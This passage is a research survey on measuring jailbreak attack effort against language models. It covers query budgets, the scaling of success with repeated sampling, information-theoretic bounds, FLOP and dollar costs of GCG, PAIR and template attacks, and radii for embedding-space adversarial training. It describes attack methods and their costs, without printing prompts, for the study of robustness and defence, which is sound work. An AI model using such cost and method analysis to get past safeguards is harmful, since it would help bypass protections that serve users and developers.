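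Some papers count candidate evaluations as queries, rather than calls to the target model. Chao and colleagues did this when they compared PAIR with GCG at "around 256,000 queries". Kaneko and Baldwin applied their cap of 2,000 queries to GCG as well. If each candidate evaluation counted as a query, that cap would stop GCG after fewer than four of its usual 500 steps.

A limit on calls per goal normally has to cover restarts too. In Luo and Han's study, one attack used 20 calls per run and could run four times within its limit of 80, while another used all 80 in a single run. The limit also restricts conversations. If an attack needs five replies from the target in each conversation, 100 calls allow only 20 conversations. In PAIR's three rounds, the target receives each new prompt without the earlier ones, so the rounds are not a conversation with the target.

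### Why researchers choose these limits

Luo and Han are unusually explicit about their reasons. They argued that a real attacker must pay for API calls and risks detection by sending many suspicious queries. These are good reasons to set a limit, but they don't explain why the limits were 5, 15, 36 or 80 calls. Luo and Han chose those numbers so that each attack could divide its calls evenly among its variants. For example, the attacks limited to 36 calls had 3, 6 or 9 variants.

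Cost is also a weak reason for a very low limit. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 to run Best-of-N with 100 samples on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reached a 50% success rate. The risk of detection could justify a lower limit, but how low depends on how quickly a provider notices and responds.

Other limits come from the needs of the experiment. Feng and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per request to measure success at 1,000 attempts accurately. Biroli wrote that there was not enough computing capacity for larger attacks. Chao and colleagues found that many short runs worked well, which explains why they split 90 queries into 30 runs of three but not why they stopped at 90.

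Researchers also take query limits from earlier work. He et al. observed that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, even when they standardise the requests and the judge. An attack can then look stronger only because its inventors allowed it more attempts.

### How repeated tries add up

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

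$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries and a 63% chance in 100.

The formula applies to a single request, and using it with an average over many requests can be badly misleading. All three sets of requests below have a one-try success rate of 1%:

| Set of requests | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
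|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has p = 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| Half have p = 0.02, half have p = 0 | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| One in 100 has p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the second set, the vulnerable half reaches 87% after 100 tries and the other half stays at zero, for an average of 43%. For a given average one-try success rate, any variation between requests lowers the success rate after repeated tries, because extra tries add little on requests that are already easy to break. The average one-try rate therefore gives only an upper limit on the success rate after repeated independent tries.

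How much a larger budget matters depends on the model. Luo and Han sent each of 100 harmful requests repeatedly, without using any attack. GPT-4o complied with 7% of the requests within 5 tries and 11% within 80. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, the rate at 80 tries would have been 69%. Vicuna, an older model, went from 58% to 98% over the same range.

The formula also requires tries that can produce different results. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) noted that the variation can come from random changes to the prompt or from randomness in the target or its defence. Without either, 100 tries would all give the same result. The paper recommended reporting the number of distinct responses divided by the number of tries, which was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments. This ratio can reveal exact repetition, but it would also be high if the target refused every time in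 different words.

Changing the prompt usually helps an attacker more than repeating it. Hughes and colleagues found that, on three leading models, trying 500 altered versions of a text prompt had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of repeating the original 500 times. Repeating the original at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's responses, barely helped.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless response in 1,000 as a jailbreak, and its errors are independent, it will record at least one false success on about 63% of requests after 1,000 tries. Hughes and colleagues therefore reviewed every apparent jailbreak by hand. Large automated studies that skip this step may be including the judge's errors in their reported success rates.

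### The power law in Best-of-N results

Hughes and colleagues found that success rates across many models and types of input roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx aN^{-b}.$$

Here N is the number of samples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model's results. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates of 41% at 100 samples and 78% at 10,000 imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in samples nearly halves the left-hand side. The formula gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 samples, which means each further increase in the success rate takes far more samples than the last.

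Of the jailbreaks that Best-of-N found within 10,000 samples, 53% to 71% appeared in the first 100 on the Claude and GPT models, compared with only 22% to 30% on Google's Gemini models. A limit of 100 samples would therefore understate the attack's success much more on the Gemini models.

Hughes and colleagues tested the power law by fitting it to the first 1,000 samples and predicting the final success rate. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text at 10,000 samples, 6.3 for images at 7,200 and 2.5 for audio at 7,200. The predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often. On some models, including GPT-4o, success rose slightly faster than the power law predicted.

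The power law may seem to conflict with the formula for repeated tries, because the chance that a single request survives falls exponentially. The difference comes from averaging over requests. Imagine that their success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share that survives N tries is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

The average share of requests that survive N tries can fall roughly as 1/N, a power law, even though each request's chance of surviving falls exponentially. The easy requests break quickly, so after many tries the average depends almost entirely on requests whose chance of breaking on any one try is close to zero.

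### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Feng and colleagues used this idea to build SABER, a method that predicts success at large budgets from a small number of tries. It assumes that success probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The even spread in the example above is the case where both equal 1. For large N, the assumption gives

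$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The value of α describes how many requests are very hard to break. A smaller α means more such requests and slower growth in success. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

To use SABER, researchers try each request n times and count the successes. They then find the α and β that make those counts most likely. The preferred version starts from the measured success rate at n and extends it:

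$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 70% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4. Increasing the limit to 1,000 tries multiplies the 30% of requests on which the attack failed by 0.1 to the power 0.4, or about 0.4. That leaves 12%, for a predicted success rate of 88%.

SABER uses the results from other requests to estimate how many of the requests with no successful attacks are merely difficult. Estimating p, the chance that a single try succeeds, separately for each request would be simpler, but a request with no successes would get an estimate of zero. The formula for repeated tries would then predict that no number of tries could succeed. A request with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 tries, but at least one success is almost certain within 1,000.

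Feng and colleagues tested SABER and a simpler approach on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. With 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler approach. Its largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. SABER's average error is lower partly because of a few easy cases in which attacks had already succeeded on nearly every request, but it also did well on most of the harder cases.

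The beta distribution passed the statistical checks in 9 of the 12 combinations, but it implies that every request will eventually break. Feng and colleagues described an extension that allows for requests that never break, which caps the success rate below 100%. But it is hard to tell from a limited number of tries whether a request can't be broken or has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking on each try.

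SABER can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. Feng and colleagues proposed reporting this number so that researchers don't have to pick one budget for everybody. They estimated the tries needed for 95% success in three cases and were off by between 4% and 19%. But they extrapolated only a short way, from 200 tries to true values between 223 and 484.

### How far can the extrapolation go?

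Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of ten. Biroli tried extrapolating by a factor of a hundred, from 100 altered prompts to 10,000, on two small Qwen models and found that the power law did not hold. The exponent that describes how quickly the surviving share falls would be constant under a power law, but it rose from about 0.1 at two samples to more than 2 after several hundred.

Biroli proposed a five-parameter model that predicts fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution does. Its estimates of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 for SABER's distribution on the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 on the larger one. The practical difference was sometimes tiny, since on the smaller model the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 samples, by which point fewer than one request in 1,000 was expected to survive.

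The number of requests in a study also shapes the curve. Halder and colleagues reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth in success. Biroli argued that this could happen simply because the set of requests is finite. Once nearly all of them have broken, the average follows the hardest one that remains, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially. In Biroli's data, the change came later when the set contained more requests. A study with 400 requests can therefore provide little information about very hard requests that occur less than once in 400.

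Biroli's main experiments added noise to the vectors inside the model, which an attacker using an ordinary chat service can't do. A smaller test with altered characters showed a similar pattern. The judge was a larger problem, because on one of the Qwen models, people agreed with it on only 14% of the responses it had flagged as harmful. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, and the five-parameter model still predicted better than SABER's distribution. The way success grows with more queries may therefore be more reliable than the success rates.

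### How much can each response give away?

Kaneko and Baldwin used information theory to study query limits. They treated an attack as an attempt to learn something unknown, such as a model's hidden instructions or whether a prompt will succeed. Each response may reveal part of the answer. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average amount by which a response Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the target T. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

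Their main result is that an attacker who wants to reduce the chance of error to ε needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. The reasoning is that N responses can reveal at most N times as much as the most informative single response. An attacker who needs a certain number of bits must therefore make at least that number divided by the bits per response. For an error rate of 1%, the formula asks for 6.6 bits. That means 67 queries if each response reveals 0.1 bits, or 14 if it reveals 0.5.

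Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven models and three kinds of attack. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the response text, about a hundred when they also saw the model's token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. For attacks that adapted to earlier responses, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated information each query revealed. Attacks that only paraphrased the request did not follow this pattern, so the result provides little evidence about repeated sampling, which also ignores earlier responses.

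The formula works better as a rule about scaling than as a strict minimum. *Spore* (2026), a study of attacks that extract private data, used the same formula and noted that a response can reveal at most one bit about a yes-or-no target. If the first response reveals that full bit, the attacker knows the answer after one query, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for an error rate of 1%. The proof is wrong because it requires more than the one bit of information that a yes-or-no answer can contain.

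For a long secret, the problem runs the other way, and the short formula asks for too little. Kaneko and Baldwin also derived a version for a target with M equally likely values, which requires at least

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 M-1}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. If a hidden text could be any of 2¹⁰⁰ strings, an attacker who accepts a 1% error rate needs 98 bits. At 0.5 bits per response, that takes at least 196 queries, compared with 14 under the short formula. A provider that wants to protect hidden instructions could use this version to choose a query limit, if it could measure the leakage accurately.

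The information leaked by each response is difficult to measure. The theory assumes that responses are independent once the target is known, and Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leakage by training a separate language model to detect it. Their method gives a lower bound on the information in a response, so an attacker may need fewer queries than the formula suggests. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, MBZUAI, added that response times and caching can leak information that the estimates miss.

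## Can attack effort be measured in computation or money?

When a budget limits calls to the target model, a GCG suffix that took 256,000 candidate evaluations to find counts as one attempt, the same as a request typed by hand. Some researchers therefore measure effort by the number of arithmetic operations an attack requires. This lets them compare very different attacks, but the totals depend heavily on what they include.

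### Work factor

Cryptographers rate a system by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. They assume that the attacker knows the design, and they ask whether an attack is feasible, because some attack is nearly always possible. With enough computation, an attacker can break a cipher by trying every key. This takes about 550 billion guesses on average for a 40-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same attack on a 128-bit key is far from feasible.

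Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this idea to jailbreaks. They described two models that comply with a harmful request, one on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both, although breaking the second model took ten times the effort. They argued that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, since perfect robustness is unrealistic.

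The measured effort of attacking a language model is only partly comparable to a cipher's work factor, which is based on the best attack known after many experts have looked for shortcuts. The language model figure reflects only the attacks the researchers ran. An attack that takes less computation or money may already exist, and a single new prompt template could make the published figure obsolete.

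### Counting the arithmetic

A forward pass is one run of a model over some text. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters reading or writing L tokens uses about

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2NL$$

FLOPs. A backward pass, which computes gradients, costs about twice as much, or 4NL. The total for an attack adds up the passes through the target, the judge and any model that helps to write the prompts. Researchers usually report it in TFLOPs, or trillions of FLOPs. (The same abbreviation often describes a chip's speed, but here it is an amount of work.)

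As an example, suppose the target and the judge each have 8 billion parameters. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, responses averaged around 250 tokens, the judge's inputs 2,000, and requests with their GCG suffixes 100.

The template attack, JailBroken, disguises the request with one of eight ready-made templates chosen at random, such as a role-play scenario or an encoding. Each step includes one response, which takes 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 TFLOPs, and one judgement, which takes 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 = 32 TFLOPs.

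A GCG step also includes a search. Ehghaghi and colleagues evaluated 128 candidate suffixes per step and counted the gradient calculation as three more forward passes. The search therefore takes 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100, or about 210 TFLOPs.

| TFLOPs for one step | Template attack | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0 | 210 |
| Response | 4 | 4 |
| Judge | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 36 | 246 |

The GCG step takes about 7 times as much computation as the template step if the judge model is counted, and 53 times as much if it isn't. Whether to count the judge matters because a real attacker can read the response and may not need one. Boreiko and colleagues count a judge only when it is part of the attack.

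Absolute compute totals are less reliable than the ratios between them. On the weakest 8-billion-parameter model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, the published compute needed to reach 50% success was 9.2 TFLOPs for templates and 59.3 for GCG. Each figure must cover at least one full step, but both are about a quarter of what the formulas give for one step. The GCG figure is still 6.4 times the template figure, close to the ratio of 6.8 in the worked example.

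FLOP counts also depend on caching, in which a model stores its computations on earlier tokens for reuse. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) accounted for caching in their totals, while Boreiko and colleagues left it out when they compared the FLOPs needed to beat different filters. FLOP counts from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat caching the same way.

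### What it cost to break ten models

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and the template attack for up to ten steps on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They repeated each run with ten random seeds. For each step limit, they recorded the share of requests on which the attack succeeded and the average computation per request. An attack used no more computation on a request after succeeding. They call the plot of success rate against computation a risk-compute curve.

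Their main summary is the average computation per request at which the attack success rate first reaches 50%. The average includes requests where the attack failed, so it is lower than the computation spent per success. An attacker who spends an average of 41 TFLOPs per request on 100 requests and succeeds on 50 of them has spent 82 TFLOPs per success.

The paper also calculates an "average efficiency", defined as the area under the curve divided by the total computation. This formula gives an average success rate, which has no unit, but the paper reports it as risk per TFLOP, so the values are hard to interpret except as a ranking.

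Four of the ten models were versions of Tulu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can confirm are correct, as in mathematics. The table gives the TFLOPs needed for 50% success, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

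| Tulu 3 version | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| After SFT | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| After DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| After RLVR | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

The model was hardest to break after SFT, the first stage of alignment. The later stages made it easier, and by the end templates needed half as much computation. The result held on a second set of 100 requests, though some of these also came from HarmBench. Tulu 3's developers had also seen safety decline after the later stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggested that DPO had trained on too few adversarial examples and that RLVR's rewards could weaken refusals, but they did not test either explanation.

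"Not reached" means only that the attack did not succeed on half of the requests within ten steps. Ten GCG steps on a model of this size use at most about 590 TFLOPs by the paper's accounting, so the 521 TFLOPs for the DPO version was already close to that maximum.

Measuring effort in computation also makes larger models look more robust, partly because they take more computation to run. When the target was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion, the computation needed for 50% success was 20 times as high for GCG but only 2.8 times as high for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues concluded that size protects far more against attacks that need a lot of computation than against those that need little. Some of that difference comes from how computation is counted. GCG's search runs on the target, so each step takes more computation as the target grows. The computation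 in a template step comes mostly from the judge, which stayed the same size. By the formulas above, a GCG step takes nearly five times as much computation on the larger model, while a template step takes only 10% more.

Extra safety training had mixed effects. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained to resist adversarial prompts in ordinary language. The computation needed for a 50% success rate rose from 31 to 45 TFLOPs for PAIR and from 21 to 25 for templates. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests against the original model but on 67% against the safety-trained version, where it needed 189 TFLOPs to reach 50%. Ehghaghi and colleagues pointed out that GCG suffixes look nothing like the prompts used in the safety training. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

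The computation needed also varies by topic. On the safety-trained model, templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests. An attacker who cares about only one topic may therefore need much less computation than the overall average.

### How success grows with computation

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how attack success changes as the attacker uses more computation. They mostly attacked classifiers, such as spam filters, because a wrong label is clearly a success for the attacker and even tiny models can do the task. Their targets ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

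Success rose smoothly with computation. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the computation spent on each input, the results roughly followed

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \approx a\log_{10}\kappa + b,$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The fraction on the left is the odds of success. Suppose a is 0.5 and the attack succeeds 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Spending 100 times as much multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the success rate to 53%. Another factor of 100 raises it to 92%. When success is already high, the failure rate falls as a power of the computation, much as it fell with the number of samples in Best-of-N.

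Howe and colleagues noted that attacking a larger model always takes more FLOPs, because every attack has to run the target. They therefore divided the compute used by the attack by the compute used to pretrain the model. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and every model in the Pythia family trained on about 300 billion tokens, so pretraining took about 1.8 trillion FLOPs per parameter. A given number of attack steps therefore uses the same fraction of pretraining compute at every model size. This method works less well for Qwen2.5, because its developers did not publish how much data each model was trained on, and Howe and colleagues had to estimate it.

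When attack effort was measured this way, larger models were often harder to break, but not always. Among Pythia models without safety training, the attack success rate on film reviews fell from nearly 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million.

### Does attack or defence gain more from extra computation?

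Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on successful attacks and measured how much more computation attackers then needed. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the computation of pretraining initially succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the attack takes about 1,800 TFLOPs and the adversarial training about 18,000. However, the developer does this training only once, while the attacker must repeat the computation for every email.

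They plotted the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic, so a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training computation doubles the computation the attacker needs. The slope was below 1 at every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much computation would make the attacker use only twice as much. A slope below 1 also means that the attack success rate rises when both sides double their computation.

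When a given fraction of pretraining compute was used for defence, attacks on larger models tended to require a larger fraction. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 6.7 billion parameters.

The results also depend on one method of defence. Howe and colleagues used GCG to generate training examples. They noted that perturbing the model's internal vectors instead would take less computation and might improve the defender's position. Changes to the attack could worsen the defender's position. The attack text was always at the end of the prompt during training, and no model became reliably robust to attack text at the beginning.

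### FLOPs or target calls?

Measuring an attack in FLOPs captures work that a count of calls to the target model misses. Ehghaghi and colleagues argued that FLOPs let researchers compare gradient searches, models that rewrite prompts, and repeated queries regardless of chip or software.

Counting FLOPs also shows when an attack uses computation inefficiently. In the worked example, one GCG search step takes about as much computation as generating 52 responses. Yet most attacks of this kind sample only one response after the search, which takes less than 0.01% of GCG's computation at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues shifted some computation from searching to sampling more responses. Across four open-weight models, this raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same FLOPs and reduced the FLOPs needed for the same success rate by up to a factor of 100.

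The same change looks worse when the budget counts target calls, because 52 extra responses use 52 calls while another search step uses none. He and colleagues objected that attacks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in their exposure to the target. A full GCG search at its original settings would take about 412,000 TFLOPs on the 8-billion-parameter model above. If the attacker runs it on a private copy, the provider might see one request. The same computation would generate about 103,000 ordinary responses, which a provider would be far more likely to notice.

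He et al. also objected that nobody outside the company can calculate the FLOPs for a closed model, because its size is usually secret. Target calls are easy to count, and every black-box attack has to make them. Providers also restrict them through rate limits, abuse detection and account suspensions. He et al. therefore used target calls as the main budget, but acknowledged that this leaves out the number of tokens, the price of the API and the human work of writing templates.

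FLOP counts can be wrong even when the model's size is known. Howe and colleagues found that their software had sometimes undercounted FLOPs when their largest Pythia model ran on several chips, and they corrected the results by hand. Counting calls to the target model is less prone to such errors.

The better unit depends on where the attack runs. FLOPs suit attacks run privately on an open-weight model, where no provider counts requests, while target calls suit attacks that depend on a hosted service. Many attacks involve both, such as GCG searches that use an open-weight model to find suffixes for a closed one, and studies of these attacks need to report both numbers. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) listed responses, FLOPs and seconds for each successful attack, but its averages left out the effort spent on failed runs.

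### Who pays for a ready-made attack?

Boreiko and colleagues pointed out that a list of finished jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOPs attack, because looking one up takes no model computation. Some automated attacks also start from prompts or suffixes that someone prepared earlier, so their measured effort leaves out that preparation. Boreiko and colleagues argued that such material has limited value because developers are likely to patch new models against it.

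When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared templates with GCG, they counted the computation GCG used to find a new suffix for each request, but counted nothing for inventing the eight templates. The figures of 41 and 521 TFLOPs for Tulu 3 therefore compare the computation needed to use an existing attack with the computation needed to make a new one. That comparison is right for an attacker who can copy the templates, but in a study of how hard attacks are to discover, it understates the effort templates require.

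An attacker can also spread the cost of a search over many uses, which accountants call amortisation. If a search costs S, each use costs u, and the attacker uses the result n times, the cost per use is

$$\frac{S}{n}+u.$$

The search for Zou and colleagues' universal GCG suffix needed up to 6.4 million evaluations. On the 8-billion-parameter model, each evaluation takes 1.6 TFLOPs, so the search takes up to about 10.2 million TFLOPs. Each later use of the suffix takes 4 TFLOPs per response.

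| Number of uses | Search cost per use (TFLOPs) | Total cost per use (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,240,000 | 10,240,004 |
| 25 | 409,600 | 409,604 |
| 1,000 | 10,240 | 10,244 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 14 |

After about 25 uses, the universal suffix costs the same per use as searching separately for each request. After a million, it costs less than half as much per use as one template step with a judge. If the suffix works only half the time, the cost per success is double the cost per use. A provider that blocks the suffix early limits how many times it can be used, so quick patching raises the attacker's cost per use even if it doesn't make the search harder.

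S is lower when the search runs on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested GCG suffixes found on another model against Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of the HarmBench requests and 6% of the second set. The paper is inconsistent about which model the suffixes came from. In the results section it is Qwen2.5-0.5B, on which the search would take about a sixteenth of the computation needed on an 8-billion-parameter model. In the methods section it is an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, which would save almost no computation.

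### Converting computation into dollars

An attack's cost in money is its FLOPs divided by the speed the hardware sustains, multiplied by the rental price. If a chip sustains 100 TFLOPs per second and costs $2 an hour, the full GCG search of 412,000 TFLOPs takes about 70 minutes and costs $2.29. If inefficient software limits the chip to 25 TFLOPs per second, the same search costs $9.16.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argued that rankings by FLOPs should carry over to dollars, because a fixed factor converts one into the other. This holds only if the price of computation is the same for every attack. Suppose a company charges $10 per million output tokens for the same model. The 103,000 responses that match the GCG search in FLOPs contain about 26 million tokens, so they would cost about $257, over 100 times as much as the search. Beyer and colleagues considered FLOPs a reasonable proxy for the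 cost of running hosted models, but a customer's bill also depends on the provider's prices.

Running times give another rough estimate. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, attacking 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours with GCG and 0.5 to 1 hour with PAIR or templates. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is 1.5 to 5 cents per request for GCG and at most half a cent for the others. These figures exclude the researchers' time, which could easily cost more than the computation. They will also go out of date as prices change, unlike FLOP counts.

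Dollar estimates can help determine whether an attack's heavy use of computation is a sign of safety. Boreiko and colleagues used PRS, their strongest attack, on Llama 2-7B with two kinds of perplexity filter. The success rate was 62% with either filter, but the median computation was 51,700 TFLOPs with the bigram filter and 234,000 with one that used the target model's own perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues called the second filter's apparent advantage a false sense of security. It increases the work factor more than fourfold, but at 100 TFLOPs per second and $2 an hour, the difference is about $1 per request, which would deter very few attackers with a serious purpose.

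## How large may a change to embeddings or activations be?

GCG has to search through separate tokens, but the model turns every token into a vector of numbers. An attacker who changes those numbers directly can follow a gradient in small steps, as in image research. These attacks are much faster than GCG, and they again require researchers to choose an epsilon, which limits how far the vectors may move.

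Researchers use attacks on embeddings or activations to train models, to estimate robustness quickly and to study attackers who have a model's weights. A radius that works well for training may not correspond to any limit on a real attacker.

### From tokens to vectors

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To process a prompt, it looks up each token's embedding and passes these vectors through a series of layers, which update them. The vectors a layer outputs are its hidden activations, or latents.

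Suppose a prompt has n tokens with embeddings E(v₁) to E(vₙ). A continuous attack adds a change δᵢ to each one and looks for the changes that make a harmful reply ŷ most likely:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \log P_\theta\big(\hat y \mid E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i.$$

An attack on activations works the same way, but adds the changes after a chosen layer. In adversarial training, the developer then adjusts the weights θ so that the model prefers a refusal y even under the worst changes δ* that the attack found:

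$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)+\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)\big].$$

Here x + δ* is the altered prompt. The limit applies to each token separately, so longer prompts allow a larger total change. If all n vectors move by ε, the Euclidean length of the total change is ε√n. The number of tokens is fixed, so the set excludes GCG suffixes at any radius, because they add tokens.

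### How researchers set the radius for training

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced two training methods that attack embeddings. CAT mixes the attacks with ordinary chat data so that the model stays useful. CAPO needs no chat data because its loss function keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

CAT and CAPO attack embeddings mainly to save computation. They need 20 passes through the model for each attack. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, needs 2,570, even though it runs GCG for only five steps at a time. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used about 166 million passes, CAT 234,000 and CAPO 553,000.

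Both methods take 10 steps and set the radius as a fraction of the average embedding length. If the average length is 5 and the fraction is 0.1, each vector may move by up to 0.5 in any direction. Scaling the radius this way makes sense because embedding lengths differ between models, but it doesn't explain the choice of fraction. For CAT, the main text gives 0.05 for Llama 2 and Mistral, 0.075 for Zephyr, and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3. An appendix instead lists 0.3 for Gemma and Phi-3.

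In practice, the need to keep the model useful limits the radius. Xhonneux and colleagues trained several versions of Gemma with different settings and reported that a larger radius made the model more robust but less useful, though an appendix describes the opposite effect. The number of steps seems to matter less. A version of CAPO that took one large step reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the usual ten steps, though each figure comes from only 40 requests.

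Latent adversarial training perturbs activations instead of embeddings. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used a version in which the attacker only tries to make the model's normal answers less likely. They perturbed one early layer, the fourth of 32 in Llama 2-7B, and tried several perturbation radii. They aimed to protect models from failures that developers had not found, and said they were not defending against someone who can alter activations. They acknowledged that the perturbation's size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

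In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker a specific harmful reply to aim for. For jailbreaks, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, limited the perturbation at each layer separately, and chose the radius by trying different values. In an experiment on removing dangerous knowledge, they used a smaller radius at one of the earlier layers because the attack otherwise prevented the training from working.

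A single radius also suits activations poorly because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 0.1 in another. A change of one unit is then a tenth of the typical variation in the first direction and ten times the typical variation in the second. Sheshadri and colleagues called the single-radius limit "arguably unnatural" for this reason and tested a rescaled version on a model they were training to forget the Harry Potter books. With the rescaled limit, the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. Casper and colleagues found no clear difference when they rescaled distances.

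*MIXAT* (2025) combines text attacks with continuous ones by rewriting a harmful request as a persuasive paraphrase and then perturbing the paraphrase's embeddings. It used a radius of 0.075 and 10 steps, following CAT's design, on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Vectors it changes | Radius, as straight-line distance | Basis for the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | Embeddings of the prompt | 0.05 to 0.3 | Scaled to the average embedding length |
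| CAPO | Embeddings of the prompt | 0.05 or 0.1 | Scaled to the average embedding length |
| MixAT | Embeddings of the prompt or a paraphrase | 0.075 | Design of CAT |
| Casper and colleagues | Activations at one early layer | Several values | Comparison of results |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Activations, usually at four layers | A separate limit at each layer | Comparison of results |

None of these radii corresponds to a limit on what an attacker can do. That is acceptable in training, where the radius is a setting like the learning rate. Researchers judge it by whether the trained model withstands real attacks and still answers ordinary questions.

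### How far apart are two words?

One way to interpret a radius is to compare it with the distance between tokens. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for BERT-tiny, a small model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. In the max norm, the closest two tokens are 0.030 apart, while the radii in the study were 0.001 and 0.002:

$$\frac{0.001}{0.030}\approx 3\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.002}{0.030}\approx 7\%.$$

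Even the larger radius covers only a fifteenth of the distance to the nearest possible word swap.

The study produces certificates, which are guarantees meant to hold for every point in the ball. Most concern attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each token. A certificate might guarantee that one attention head always gives the most weight to the same word. Others cover the model's output. At a radius of 0.002, Zhang, Huang and colleagues certified 95 of 100 BERT-tiny classifications of text as positive or negative.

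Such a certificate covers any combination of tiny changes to all the vectors. The original sentence is the only text inside the ball, because replacing even one word moves a vector too far, and adding or deleting a word changes the number of vectors. The certificates for whole networks also depend partly on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor, although searches for counterexamples found none.

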